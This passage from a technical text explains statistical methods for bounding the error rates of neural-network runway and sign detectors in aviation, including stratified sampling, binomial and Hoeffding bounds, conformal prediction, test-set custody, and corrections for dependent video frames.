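To weight rare cases as Durand and colleagues recommend, a team divides operation into conditions, called strata, and takes a random sample of images within each. If condition $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the images in operation, and the network errs on $e_k$ of the $n_k$ test images from that condition, the stratified estimate of the true error rate is

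$$\hat R = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{e_k}{n_k}.$$

In the following example, a low sun is rare but the team gives it half of the test set.

| Condition | Share of operation | Test images | Errors | Test error rate | Upper limit, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 95% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.51% |
| Low sun | 5% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 11.4% |

The stratified estimate is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0069. Dividing all 204 errors by all 4,000 images would give 0.051, more than seven times as much. Here this mistake makes the network look worse than it is, but it would have the opposite effect if the team had added extra images from an easy condition.

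To get an upper bound, the team calculates an exact binomial upper limit for each condition and applies the weights to these limits, which gives about 1.1 percent. Each limit has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, so both limits, and therefore their weighted sum, hold with at least 95 percent confidence. This bound is slightly pessimistic because the two error rates are unlikely to both be as high as their limits. A normal approximation to the weighted estimate gives about 0.86 percent, but that figure is less trustworthy because there were only four errors in normal light.

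Weighting each image by its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test set also corrects for oversampling, and gives the same result. A low-sun image gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a normal one 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the weighted error count is 200 × 0.1 + 4 × 1.9 = 27.6. Dividing by the 4,000 test images again gives an error rate of 0.0069. Very large weights are a warning sign because a single error can then change the estimate substantially. If a condition makes up 40 percent of operation but the team has only ten images of it, one error among those ten changes the estimate by 0.04.

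The variance of the estimate is smallest when the number of images in each condition is proportional to $w_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, where $r_k$ is the condition's true error rate. With the rates in the table, about 74 percent of the images should come from normal light, so an even split is less efficient. Low sun still gets five times its natural share, because a condition in which errors are common takes more images to measure precisely. A team that wants a separate limit for low-sun landings may have good reason to collect more images of them.

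The binomial limits assume exact shares, but the shares are also estimates. If the sun is actually low during 8 percent of operation, the calculation in the table gives 1.4 percent instead of 1.1. A cautious team uses the highest plausible share for the worst condition, or computes an upper limit for that share and includes in $\delta$ the chance that the limit is wrong.

A condition with no test images has no measured error rate, so the only safe upper limit on that rate is 1, which adds the condition's entire share of operation to the bound. The effect of untested conditions on the bound therefore depends on how often they occur in operation, not on how many there are. A test set that covers 3 percent of the conditions may account for 99 percent of flights or for almost none.

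Treating every cell of a fine grid as a stratum isn't practical. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent takes 299 error-free images per cell, or about 103 million for the runway detector's 345,600 cells. Teams have to stratify by a few broad conditions that strongly affect performance and sample randomly within each stratum.

### What the parameters leave out

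Two images can have the same distance, glide slope, sun angle, visibility and runway type and still look very different. One runway may have black tyre marks over its painted numbers, a parallel road beside it or a row of construction vehicles at its edge. There may be an insect on the lens. The MLEAP Consortium notes that with inputs such as images, developers often can't identify all the relevant features, even after collecting the data.

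Random sampling deals with this problem without anyone having to name the features. If the test images come from randomly chosen flights of the actual operation, tyre marks and insects appear in them about as often as they will in service. Matching the listed parameters doesn't have this effect. A team can take all its low-sun, clear-weather images at one airfield, and every parameter will have the right frequency even though all those images show the same runway. Images from a simulator have the same weakness, because they contain only the details that someone programmed.

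The stratified bound also holds only if its 2,000 low-sun images are a random sample of all low-sun images in operation. If they come from three evenings at one airfield, the limit of 11.4 percent applies only to those evenings.

One way to check whether test images resemble operational ones is to train a second network, a classifier, to tell them apart. The team collects equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on some of the flights and measures its accuracy on the others. No flight must appear in both sets, since the classifier could then score well by recognising individual flights. If the two sources are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time, and with 1,000 independent images its accuracy would exceed 52.6 percent by luck only about one time in 20.

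Suppose the classifier labels 60 percent of the test images and 40 percent of the operational ones as "test", so it is right 60 percent of the time. The kind of image it labels "test" is then 20 percentage points more common in the test set than in operation. Engineers can look at the images it sorts most confidently to see how the two sets differ. The difference may be harmless, such as a change in image compression, or it may be a missing type of runway that belongs on the list of parameters.

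A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence, because it may have had too little data or be a poor classifier. The classifier also can't detect rare differences. If 0.1 percent of operational images show something that never appears in the test set, even a perfect classifier gains at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy from it. A detector that fails on all of those images has an error rate at least 0.1 percentage points higher than measured in the test, which is ten times the rate allowed by a requirement of one miss in 10,000.

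The check also needs operational images, and before the system enters service these can come only from trial flights. Until then, much depends on how the team collected its data. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, a final independent review confirms that the data match the requirements, including completeness and representativeness. Examining failures can also reveal missing parameters. If most of the missed runways have snow at their edges, the team should add snow as a parameter and find out how common it is.

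### What MLEAP found with aviation data

The MLEAP Consortium tried a range of existing methods on three applications: finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, transcribing air traffic control radio, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Several methods didn't work on some of the data, and none measured completeness or representativeness directly.

The photographs lacked the information needed for a grid. Their ODD covered all pictures of airframes in acceptable light and without too much blur, and no tags recorded whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors. There were 3,659 training images for dents but only 28 for lightning strikes, with six more for validation and three for testing. The consortium plotted cut-outs of the damage as points using principal component analysis, which condenses each image into a few numbers. The points for lightning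 strikes were thinly scattered, but the plot did not show whether strikes vary little and the sample was unrepresentative, or they vary greatly and the sample covered them poorly.

The consortium then added altered copies of the images, 20 for each original lightning sample and five for each dent. The lightning plot filled up, which the consortium took as a sign of better completeness. That conclusion is doubtful, because altered copies of 28 photographs contain no new lightning strikes. The pattern of the dents changed in a way that suggested worse representativeness, which is a useful warning. The consortium also examined which parts of the network the images activated and saw a hint of good representativeness, but with only three test images, this is very weak evidence.

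The radio recordings had labels for the speaker's sex, role and accent. A search for under-represented combinations identified women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. Women made 25 percent of the recordings, against a reference figure of 4.9 percent for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians together. Among pilots, women's share was 5.6 percent, close to the reference of about 5 percent, but among controllers it was 49.5 percent, against about 20 percent. A stratified error rate for controllers would therefore weight women's recordings by 0.4 and men's by 1.6. The pilots' recordings would need almost no correction for sex.

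The ACAS Xu data come from a table that spans the entire input range, so the consortium saw little point in searching it for gaps. To judge representativeness, it needed to know how often different encounters happen, and for several parameters it assumed that all values were equally likely. It also sorted distances into risk classes it had defined itself, found that 95 percent of the data counted as "safe", and concluded that the classes were wrong. The consortium says these results demonstrate the method and do not measure the quality of the data. Without encounter records, a judgement of representativeness can be no more reliable than the assumed encounter frequencies.

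The consortium considered getting reliable information about how often things happen in operation one of the main difficulties, and it found no ready-made method for setting clear data requirements before collection. It recommends combining several methods before and after training. As a first step, it proposes that developers document how they ensured both properties and that experts judge the reasoning.

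Later work has concentrated on defining the ODD and checking coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, offers a procedure for deriving the ODD from the concept of operations, because EASA's guidance provides no further help with this step. For self-driving cars, *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* presents a partly automated tool that uses AI to check whether a data set contains the attributes of an ODD. Stefani and colleagues' coverage ratio counts every cell equally, however rarely an aircraft enters it. They would let applicants leave out very improbable cells if the certification authority agrees, but identifying those cells again requires the joint frequencies.

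## Computing the bound from a held-out test set

Once a team has a random sample of labelled images from the input distribution, calculating a bound takes one line of code. The choice of formula still matters, because labelled flight images are expensive and one formula may need four times as many images as another to support the same claim. All the usual formulas assume that the images are independent, so a team that tests on video frames has to correct for the dependence between frames.

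### Hoeffding's inequality and Pai's 26,393 images

Pai's sign detector may miss a sign in at most 12.4 percent of images, and its miss rate in the test must be at most 10 percent. Pai uses half of the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance $t$ and keeps the other half as a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of images that keeps the measured rate within 0.012 of the true one, except with probability $\delta = 0.001$:

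$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2} = \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2}, \quad\text{so } n = 26{,}393.$$

If the detector missed 10 percent of these images, its true miss rate would be at most 11.2 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence.

The textbook proof, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out in full, is short. Give each image a score $X_i$ between 0 and 1, here 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Let $R$ be the true average score and $\hat R$ the average over the $n$ test images. For any positive number $\lambda$,

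$$\Pr(R-\hat R\ge t)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda nt}\prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(R-X_i)}\big]\;\le\; e^{-\lambda nt+n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The first inequality is Markov's, which says that a positive quantity is at least $a$ with probability at most its average divided by $a$. Because the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The second inequality follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds each of these averages by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Setting $\lambda = 4t$ minimizes the resulting bound, giving $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument works for deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in Pai's formula.

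A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so the one-sided version is enough. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The 8 in the lemma allows for the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4 and occurs when the network errs on half of the images. A detector that rarely errs has a much smaller variance, but the formula does not account for this. After 1,000 images without an error, the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, although the same data support a limit of 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore most useful for rough planning, before anyone knows the error rate.

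### The exact binomial bound

If the network is fixed before the test and the images are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and a team can calculate with that distribution directly. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this method, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. For $k$ errors in $n$ images, the upper limit is the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

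$$U(k)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

The bound is false when the true error rate $R$ is above $U(k)$. By the definition of $U$, a network with such an error rate produces $k$ or fewer errors with probability below $\delta$. Let $k^*$ be the highest error count $k$ for which $R > U(k)$. The bound is false only when the test finds $k^*$ or fewer errors, which happens with probability below $\delta$.

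Software can compute $U(k)$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. Many programs return a two-sided interval instead of a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is a one-sided limit at 97.5 percent confidence.

For 650 misses in 6,500 images, the exact limit at 99.9 percent confidence is just under 0.112. This is the claim for which Pai's calculation needs 26,393 images, about four times as many. Part of the saving comes from dropping the lower limit, which reduces Hoeffding's figure to 23,986. Most of it comes from the variance, which is about 0.1 at a miss rate of 11 percent instead of 0.25. Langford also gives a sharper inequality that takes this into account. It limits the probability of $k$ or fewer errors to $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(k/n\,\|\,R)}$, where

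$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

measures how far apart two error rates are. With this inequality, the detector needs about 9,240 images. The exact calculation needs only 6,500 because it adds up the actual binomial probabilities instead of an overestimate of them.

Pai's safety margin increases the number of test images required by almost as much as the loose inequality does. Without the margin, about 1,750 images would be enough to bring the exact limit down to 0.124.

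These sample sizes apply when the detector misses 10 percent of the test images. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 10 percent will miss more than that about half of the time and fail. With a true rate of 9 percent, it would pass a test on 6,500 images more than 99 percent of the time, so developers should aim for a lower miss rate than the requirement specifies.

Pai acknowledges that 26,393 is pessimistic and suggests approximating the binomial by a normal distribution. In this example the approximation gives about 5,970 images, which is 8 percent too few. The approximation is less accurate when errors are rare. For four errors in 2,000 images, it gives an upper limit of 0.40 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, while the exact limit is 0.51 percent. Langford points out that with no errors it gives an interval of zero width, however small the test set is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM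 Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, warns against the approximation for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. That threshold is too low when errors are rare, because the accuracy of the approximation also depends on the number of errors.

The same paper calls the exact interval conservative. Error counts are whole numbers, so the chance of a false bound is usually somewhat below $\delta$. This conservatism is a minor drawback in a safety case.

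### Tests without errors

If the test finds no errors, the exact bound has a simple form. A network with error rate $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ independent images without an error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to $\delta$ gives the zero-error bound

$$R \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, this bound is about $3/n$. The table gives the exact number of error-free images the team needs, and the approximate number of images it needs if it allows one error.

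| Error rate to show | Images, no errors | Images, one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 474,000 |

For rates below 10⁻⁵, direct testing usually costs too much and teams need other evidence as well.

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest images to support a given limit, but good networks often fail it. At 95 percent confidence, a network with half the permitted error rate passes only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74 percent. For Pai's detector, 59 images without a miss would support the limit of 0.112 at 99.9 percent confidence, but a detector that misses 10 percent of images would pass that test only about once in 500 attempts.

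The team has to choose the number of images and the number of permitted errors before the test. Suppose it plans for 299 images with no errors permitted, finds one error, and continues to 473 images because that number allows one error. A network with an error rate of exactly 1 percent passes this extended test 7.6 percent of the time, so the confidence level is 92.4 percent, not 95 percent.

### Errors measured on a scale

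A runway detector's corner positions are more or less accurate, not simply right or wrong. To limit the average error, a team can divide each error by the largest possible one, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and use Hoeffding's inequality. However, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out, Hoeffding intervals stay wide even when the variance is very low. The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil uses the variance $V$ measured in the test. With confidence $1-\delta$,

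$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains the advantage over older variance-based bounds, which require knowing the true variance in advance.

In a hypothetical example, the system caps corner errors at 50 pixels, and 5,000 test images have a mean error of 2 pixels with a standard deviation of 2.5. At 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.87 pixels on the true mean, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives 2.18. The last term of the empirical Bernstein formula is large for small samples, so Hoeffding's inequality would give the tighter bound in this example with fewer than about 65 images.

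The Bernstein bound also works for scores of 0 and 1, but the exact binomial bound is better for those, as the last column shows for Pai's detector.

| Bound | When to use it | Images for a limit of 0.112 at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | Rough planning; scores of unknown variance | 26,393 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Average of scores with low variance | about 12,300 |
| Exact binomial | Right-or-wrong scores | about 6,500 |
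| Exact binomial, no errors | Networks that almost never err | 59 |

(The first three figures are for a test that finds 10 percent misses.)

Dalla Corte prefers the exceedance rate because the average error can be low even when a few errors are dangerous. If engineers know the largest safe error, they can count every larger one as a failure and use the exact binomial bound. If they don't, they can set the permitted share of failures and find the corresponding error size.

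The simplest answer is the largest error in the test. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, proves that with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future errors will exceed it, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If the largest of 299 corner errors is 7 pixels, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of future errors will exceed 7 pixels. This follows from the zero-error bound, because no error in the sample exceeds the largest one. With 1,000 images, the same claim holds for the fifth-largest error, so a single outlier matters less.

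An engineer who chooses the threshold after seeing the errors needs a bound that holds for every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Blohm also discusses, keeps the measured exceedance rate within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true one at all thresholds. Reducing this tolerance, $\varepsilon$, to 1 percentage point takes 18,445 images at 95 percent confidence, compared with 299 when the threshold is the largest error. The number of images grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

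### Conformal prediction

A quantile bound can also provide a margin that the system adds to its output in flight. Conformal prediction is a method for calculating such margins. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that draw a box around the runway. The next stage of the landing system searches for the runway corners only inside that box, so a box that cuts off a corner can cause an error in the position estimate.

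The team sets aside calibration images not used in training. For each one, it measures how far the box must grow to contain the whole runway. It sorts these $n$ scores from smallest to largest, picks the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and enlarges every future box by that amount. The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ places among the calibration scores, so the enlarged box contains the runway with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

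Zouzou and colleagues calculated a separate margin for each side of the box, allowing each a failure probability of $\alpha/4$ so that the total stays within $\alpha$. They tested two detectors on LARD, a public collection of synthetic and real landing images, with $\alpha = 0.3$. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 percent of cases, against a target of 70 percent, and the average margin was 7 to 12 pixels. Without enlargement, very few boxes contained the whole runway, even though both detectors had an average precision of more than 96 percent when scored on overlap alone.

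A target of 70 percent is much too low for landing, and a stricter one needs far more data. The rank can't be higher than $n$, so $\alpha$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With four separate margins, a target of 99.99 percent needs at least 39,999 calibration images. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed runways, because the scores come from detected runways and there is no box to enlarge when the network finds nothing. A team would have to limit the miss rate separately.

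### What each guarantee averages over

*Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, points out that the conformal guarantee holds on average over both the calibration set and the new image. Suppose a team uses 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.01$, so the margin is the largest of the 99 scores. Some calibration sets happen to contain a very difficult image and produce a large margin, while others produce one that is too small. On average, the margin covers 99 percent of future images, but it covers less than 99 percent for 37 percent of calibration sets, and less than 98 percent for 13 percent of them.

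*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this share follows a beta distribution when the data are i.i.d. and no two scores are equal. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the share does not necessarily follow a beta distribution if the images are dependent or their distribution shifts.

An aircraft flies with one margin from one calibration set, so an average over calibration sets is weak evidence for certification. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of the guarantee with confidence level $1-\delta$, meaning that for at least that share of calibration sets, the margin covers at least a share $1-\alpha$ of future images. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires 299 calibration images, compared with 99 for the average guarantee. The quantile bound also requires 299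 because the calculation is the same.

Risk control applies this idea to other adjustable settings. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses the exact binomial bound to choose a threshold. A team could choose a box margin the same way, by counting the calibration failures at each candidate margin and picking the smallest margin whose upper limit on the failure rate is acceptable. With 5,000 images and a permitted failure rate of 1 percent, it could accept up to 38 failures at 95 percent confidence. Trying many margins requires no correction, because a larger box always contains everything a smaller one does. A setting that reduces some errors and increases others doesn't have this property. Another method, conformal risk control, can limit graded losses such as the average share of the runway outside the box, but its guarantee again averages over calibration sets.

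All of these bounds also average over the input distribution. Suppose the sun is low in 5 percent of images. A margin that covers 99 percent of the other images but only 19 percent of the low-sun images still covers 95 percent overall. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that such gaps can have serious consequences when the stakes are high.

To get a guarantee for low sun, the team must calculate a separate bound from low-sun images. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) does this for $K$ groups of inputs, using an exact binomial interval with failure probability $\delta/K$ for each, so that all $K$ intervals hold simultaneously with confidence $1-\delta$. For eight lighting conditions and a limit of 1 percent in each, this takes 505 error-free images per condition, instead of the 299 needed for a single bound. Each bound still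 applies only to the average error rate over all images in its condition. Without further assumptions, no sample can provide a useful guarantee for each individual image.

| Method | Over test or calibration sets | Over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, Bernstein, binomial and quantile bounds | Holds for at least 1 − δ of sets | Average over all inputs |
| Basic conformal prediction; conformal risk control | Average over sets | Average over all inputs |
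| Conformal prediction with a confidence level | Holds for at least 1 − δ of sets | Average over all inputs |
| Separate binomial bounds for K conditions | All hold for at least 1 − δ of sets, using δ/K each | Average within each condition |

### Choosing among 100 networks

Suppose developers test 100 networks on the same 1,000 images and choose the one with the fewest errors. Suppose every network has a true error rate of 1 percent and their errors are independent. The networks make ten errors on average, but the best one will probably make only three or so. The exact binomial upper bound for three errors is 0.77 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is below the true rate. The bound for the chosen network will be too low about 95 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent for a network chosen before testing.

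The union bound provides a correction. The probability that at least one of 100 bounds is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. If the team calculates each bound with $\delta/100$ instead of $\delta$, all 100 bounds hold simultaneously with confidence $1-\delta$, including the one for the winning network. In the example, the limit for three errors rises to about 1.4 percent, and the bound is true. The correction works even when the networks make similar errors, but it is then stricter than necessary.

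Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, the required number of images grows much more slowly than the number of candidate networks. For Pai's tolerance, choosing among 100 networks raises the number of images from 26,393 to 42,383 with Hoeffding's inequality, and from about 6,500 to about 12,300 with the exact bound. Showing an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ at 95 percent confidence, when the test produces no errors, takes about 76,000 images instead of 30,000. Choosing the network on a validation set and testing only that one usually takes fewer images.

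Detection thresholds, image filters and confirmation rules are also part of the system being tested. A developer who uses the test set to pick one of 100 thresholds has chosen among 100 systems, even if the network's parameters never changed.

### Controlling access to the test set

Seldin stresses that whether the estimate is biased depends only on how people use the data, not on whether they call it a "test set". A team that compares its best neural network with its best older method on the test set and keeps the winner has used that set for selection. Seldin advises keeping fresh data "in a locker until the final evaluation moment".

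Langford describes testing as an exchange between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a network before learning anything about the test examples. A development team can enforce this by having an outside custodian hold the test images and labels. Before the test, the developers hand over the final network file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. They also set down in writing the definition of an error, the sample size, the confidence level and the pass criterion. The custodian logs every evaluation, including failed and abandoned ones, because the union bound depends on the total number of evaluations.

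The correction for 100 networks applies only if their designs don't depend on earlier test results. When developers need several attempts, it can still apply if feedback is strictly limited. Suppose the custodian reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass. A fifth attempt can then follow only four fails, so the test images can't have influenced its design in any other way. Using $\delta/10$ for each test covers up to ten attempts. If the custodian also describes the failures, as Durand and colleagues allow, this argument no longer works, and the next test needs new images.

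### Wrong labels

The test compares the network's output with labels, which may be wrong. Let $\eta$ be the share of images with a wrong label. The comparison can give the wrong result only on those images, so the true error rate differs from the rate of disagreement with the labels by at most $\eta$.

Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and the test set has 100,000 images. A perfect network would be scored as wrong on about 100 images, and the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.12 percent. More dangerously, if the annotators labelled some taxiways as runways in both the training and the test images, the network may learn this mistake and match every label. The bound for zero observed errors would then be 0.003 percent, although the true error rate is 0.1 percent.

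The team has to check the images on which the network and the label disagree, as well as a random sample of those on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements removes errors that came from wrong labels but misses the mistakes that the network shares with the labels, so the corrected error rate tends to be too low.

If an audit of $m$ random labels finds no mistake, the rate of wrong labels $\eta$ is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/m$ with confidence $1-\delta$. To show a true error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95 percent confidence, a team could allow 5 × 10⁻⁵ each for disagreements and wrong labels, at 97.5 percent confidence each. The team would need about 74,000 images without a disagreement and 74,000 audited labels without a mistake. The audit must check the labels against a better source than another annotator looking at the same picture. For runway corners, engineers can calculate the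 correct positions from surveyed runway coordinates and a precise record of the aircraft's position and attitude.

Small inaccuracies in the labels can also hide failures. If labelled corners may be off by up to 2 pixels and the permitted error is 5 pixels, a measured error of 4 pixels could be a true error of 6. The team should therefore count every measured error above 3 pixels as a failure.

### Testing the network on flight hardware

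A bound computed for the developers' version of a network may not hold after the network is converted to run on an aircraft's computer, because small changes in numerical precision or image scaling can alter its outputs. If the system discards detections that score below 0.7, a drop in score from 0.701 to 0.699 turns a correct detection into a miss. The safest approach is to run the whole test set through the network and the processing before and after it on the installed hardware, and to count late or missing outputs as errors.

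If the flight computer arrives late in the project, the team can instead compare the installed system with the version it has already tested. The installed system's error rate is at most the original's error rate plus the probability that one is right and the other wrong on the same image. To bound that probability, engineers can run both versions on new images and count every difference large enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The images need no labels, which makes large samples practical, but they must still be independent draws from the input distribution. If about 36,900 images show no such difference, the added error rate is at most 10⁻⁴ with 97.5 percent confidence. Adding this to a 97.5 percent bound on the original's error rate gives a 95 percent bound for the installed system. The same comparison works after a software update.

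The computer running the network can also fail. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, argue that a hazard analysis must count these failures as well as the network's errors. The probability of a hardware failure comes from reliability data, because a test on images usually ends long before a component wears out.

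## Correcting for dependent images: a landing system as the worked case

A team that tests on video frames can still use most of the formulas for a performance bound if it first works out how many independent images the video is equivalent to. Daedalean's camera-based landing system, which the company studied with the FAA in 2020 and 2021, is a good case for trying this correction. Balduzzi and colleagues published a performance bound for the system and measured how long its errors persist, but they calculated the bound as if the images were independent.

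### Why flight images depend on one another

A 90-second approach produces 540 images at six frames per second. Haze or a tree in front of a runway corner will usually affect many of them in a row. The errors may be less dependent than the images, because a network can also make an error on one image but not on the next. The team therefore has to measure the correlation between errors rather than between images.

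Approaches to the same runway share its markings, its surroundings and its entry in the navigation database. On one of Daedalean's test flights, the database gave a slightly wrong runway width, and the system underestimated its distance from the runway and its height above it. The same error would affect other approaches to that runway until somebody corrected the entry. Flights on the same day share the weather, the position of the camera and any dirt on its lens. Correcting for dependence between neighbouring frames does not account for dependence between flights that share a runway or a day.

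### Effective sample size

Let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be the errors on $n$ consecutive images, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho(t)$ be the correlation between errors $t$ frames apart. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by $n^2$. There are $n-t$ pairs at a separation of $t$ frames, and each pair counts twice, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+2\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{t}{n}\Big)\rho(t)\Big]\approx\frac{\sigma^2\,\tau}{n},\qquad \tau=1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho(t).$$

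The quantity $\tau$ is the integrated autocorrelation time, measured here in frames. Independent images would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the $n$ dependent images are worth only $n_{\text{eff}}=n/\tau$ independent ones, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. Intervals for the average widen by a factor of $\sqrt\tau$. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 between frames two apart, and so on, then $\tau$ is 19, and 1,900 images are worth 100 independent ones.

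Definitions of the autocorrelation time differ by a factor of two. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) and Balduzzi and colleagues use the definition above. *The step scaling function of QCD at negative flavor number*, a particle physics paper, uses half that value and therefore divides $n$ by $2\tau$. Taking a time from one source and a formula from another can easily double or halve the computed effective sample size.

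$\tau$ is also hard to estimate. At long separations the measured correlations are mostly noise, so analysts cut the sum off, but an early cut misses correlations that fade slowly. In simulations of random walks, *Critical Exponents, Hyperscaling and Universal Amplitude Ratios* found that a standard automatic cutoff underestimated $\tau$ by a factor of two to three. *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis* describes another method, dividing the series into blocks and averaging each one. If the blocks are long enough, their averages are nearly independent, and the scatter of those averages shows the real uncertainty. For flight data, a whole approach or a whole flight makes a natural block.

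When images come in groups, survey statisticians use a simpler formula. Suppose each group contains $m$ images, any two images in the same group have correlation $\rho$, and different groups are independent. Each image then has $m-1$ correlated companions, so the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

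The factor in square brackets is the design effect. In large groups, even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 540 images per approach and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 28. The effective sample size of $K$ groups can never exceed $K/\rho$, however many images each group contains, so twenty flights with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to at most 200 independent images.

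Both formulas describe the variance of an average, so putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact binomial bound is only an approximation. It is least trustworthy when the test finds few errors, because the team then has little data to estimate the correlation.

### Splitting and resampling by flight or runway

Dependence also affects how a team should divide its data. If it assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, many test images will have a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each landing sequence within one set, as Durand and colleagues do, prevents this, but images of the same runway can still end up in both sets.

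The choice of test images strongly affected the measured error of Daedalean's network. Part-way through training, Balduzzi and colleagues measured how accurately the network located the vanishing point, where the sides of the runway would meet if extended. The median vertical error was 1.6 pixels on randomly selected images, between 1.0 and 6.2 pixels on held-out approaches to three runways that also appeared in training, and 16.8 pixels on runways new to the network. The 95th percentile rose from 16.8 pixels on the random images to 292 on the new runways.

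Whether to hold out whole approaches or whole runways depends on the claim being tested. Durand and colleagues deliberately train on every runway where their aircraft is expected to land, including those at 65 airports the airline serves. For that operation, holding out whole approaches to known runways is a fair test. If an aircraft may land anywhere, the network needs to be tested on runways that were not in its training data.

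Once the team has independent units, it can calculate the uncertainty directly from them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 40 independent flights produce 500 test images each, the average miss rate is 1 percent, and the miss rate varies between flights with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the average is $2/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.32 percentage points. Treating the 20,000 images as independent would give 0.07. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two errors, about 20, so the images carry about as much information as 990 independent ones. With a t distribution, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is 1.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if the images are treated as independent.

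A bootstrap can do the same job without a formula for the variance. The team draws 40 flights at random from its 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the miss rate. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as an approximate upper limit. The team must draw whole flights, because drawing single images would break up the groups and produce the narrow interval again. With only a handful of flights, the intervals still tend to be too narrow. The bootstrap is useless when the test finds no misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero.

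### Daedalean's system and its data

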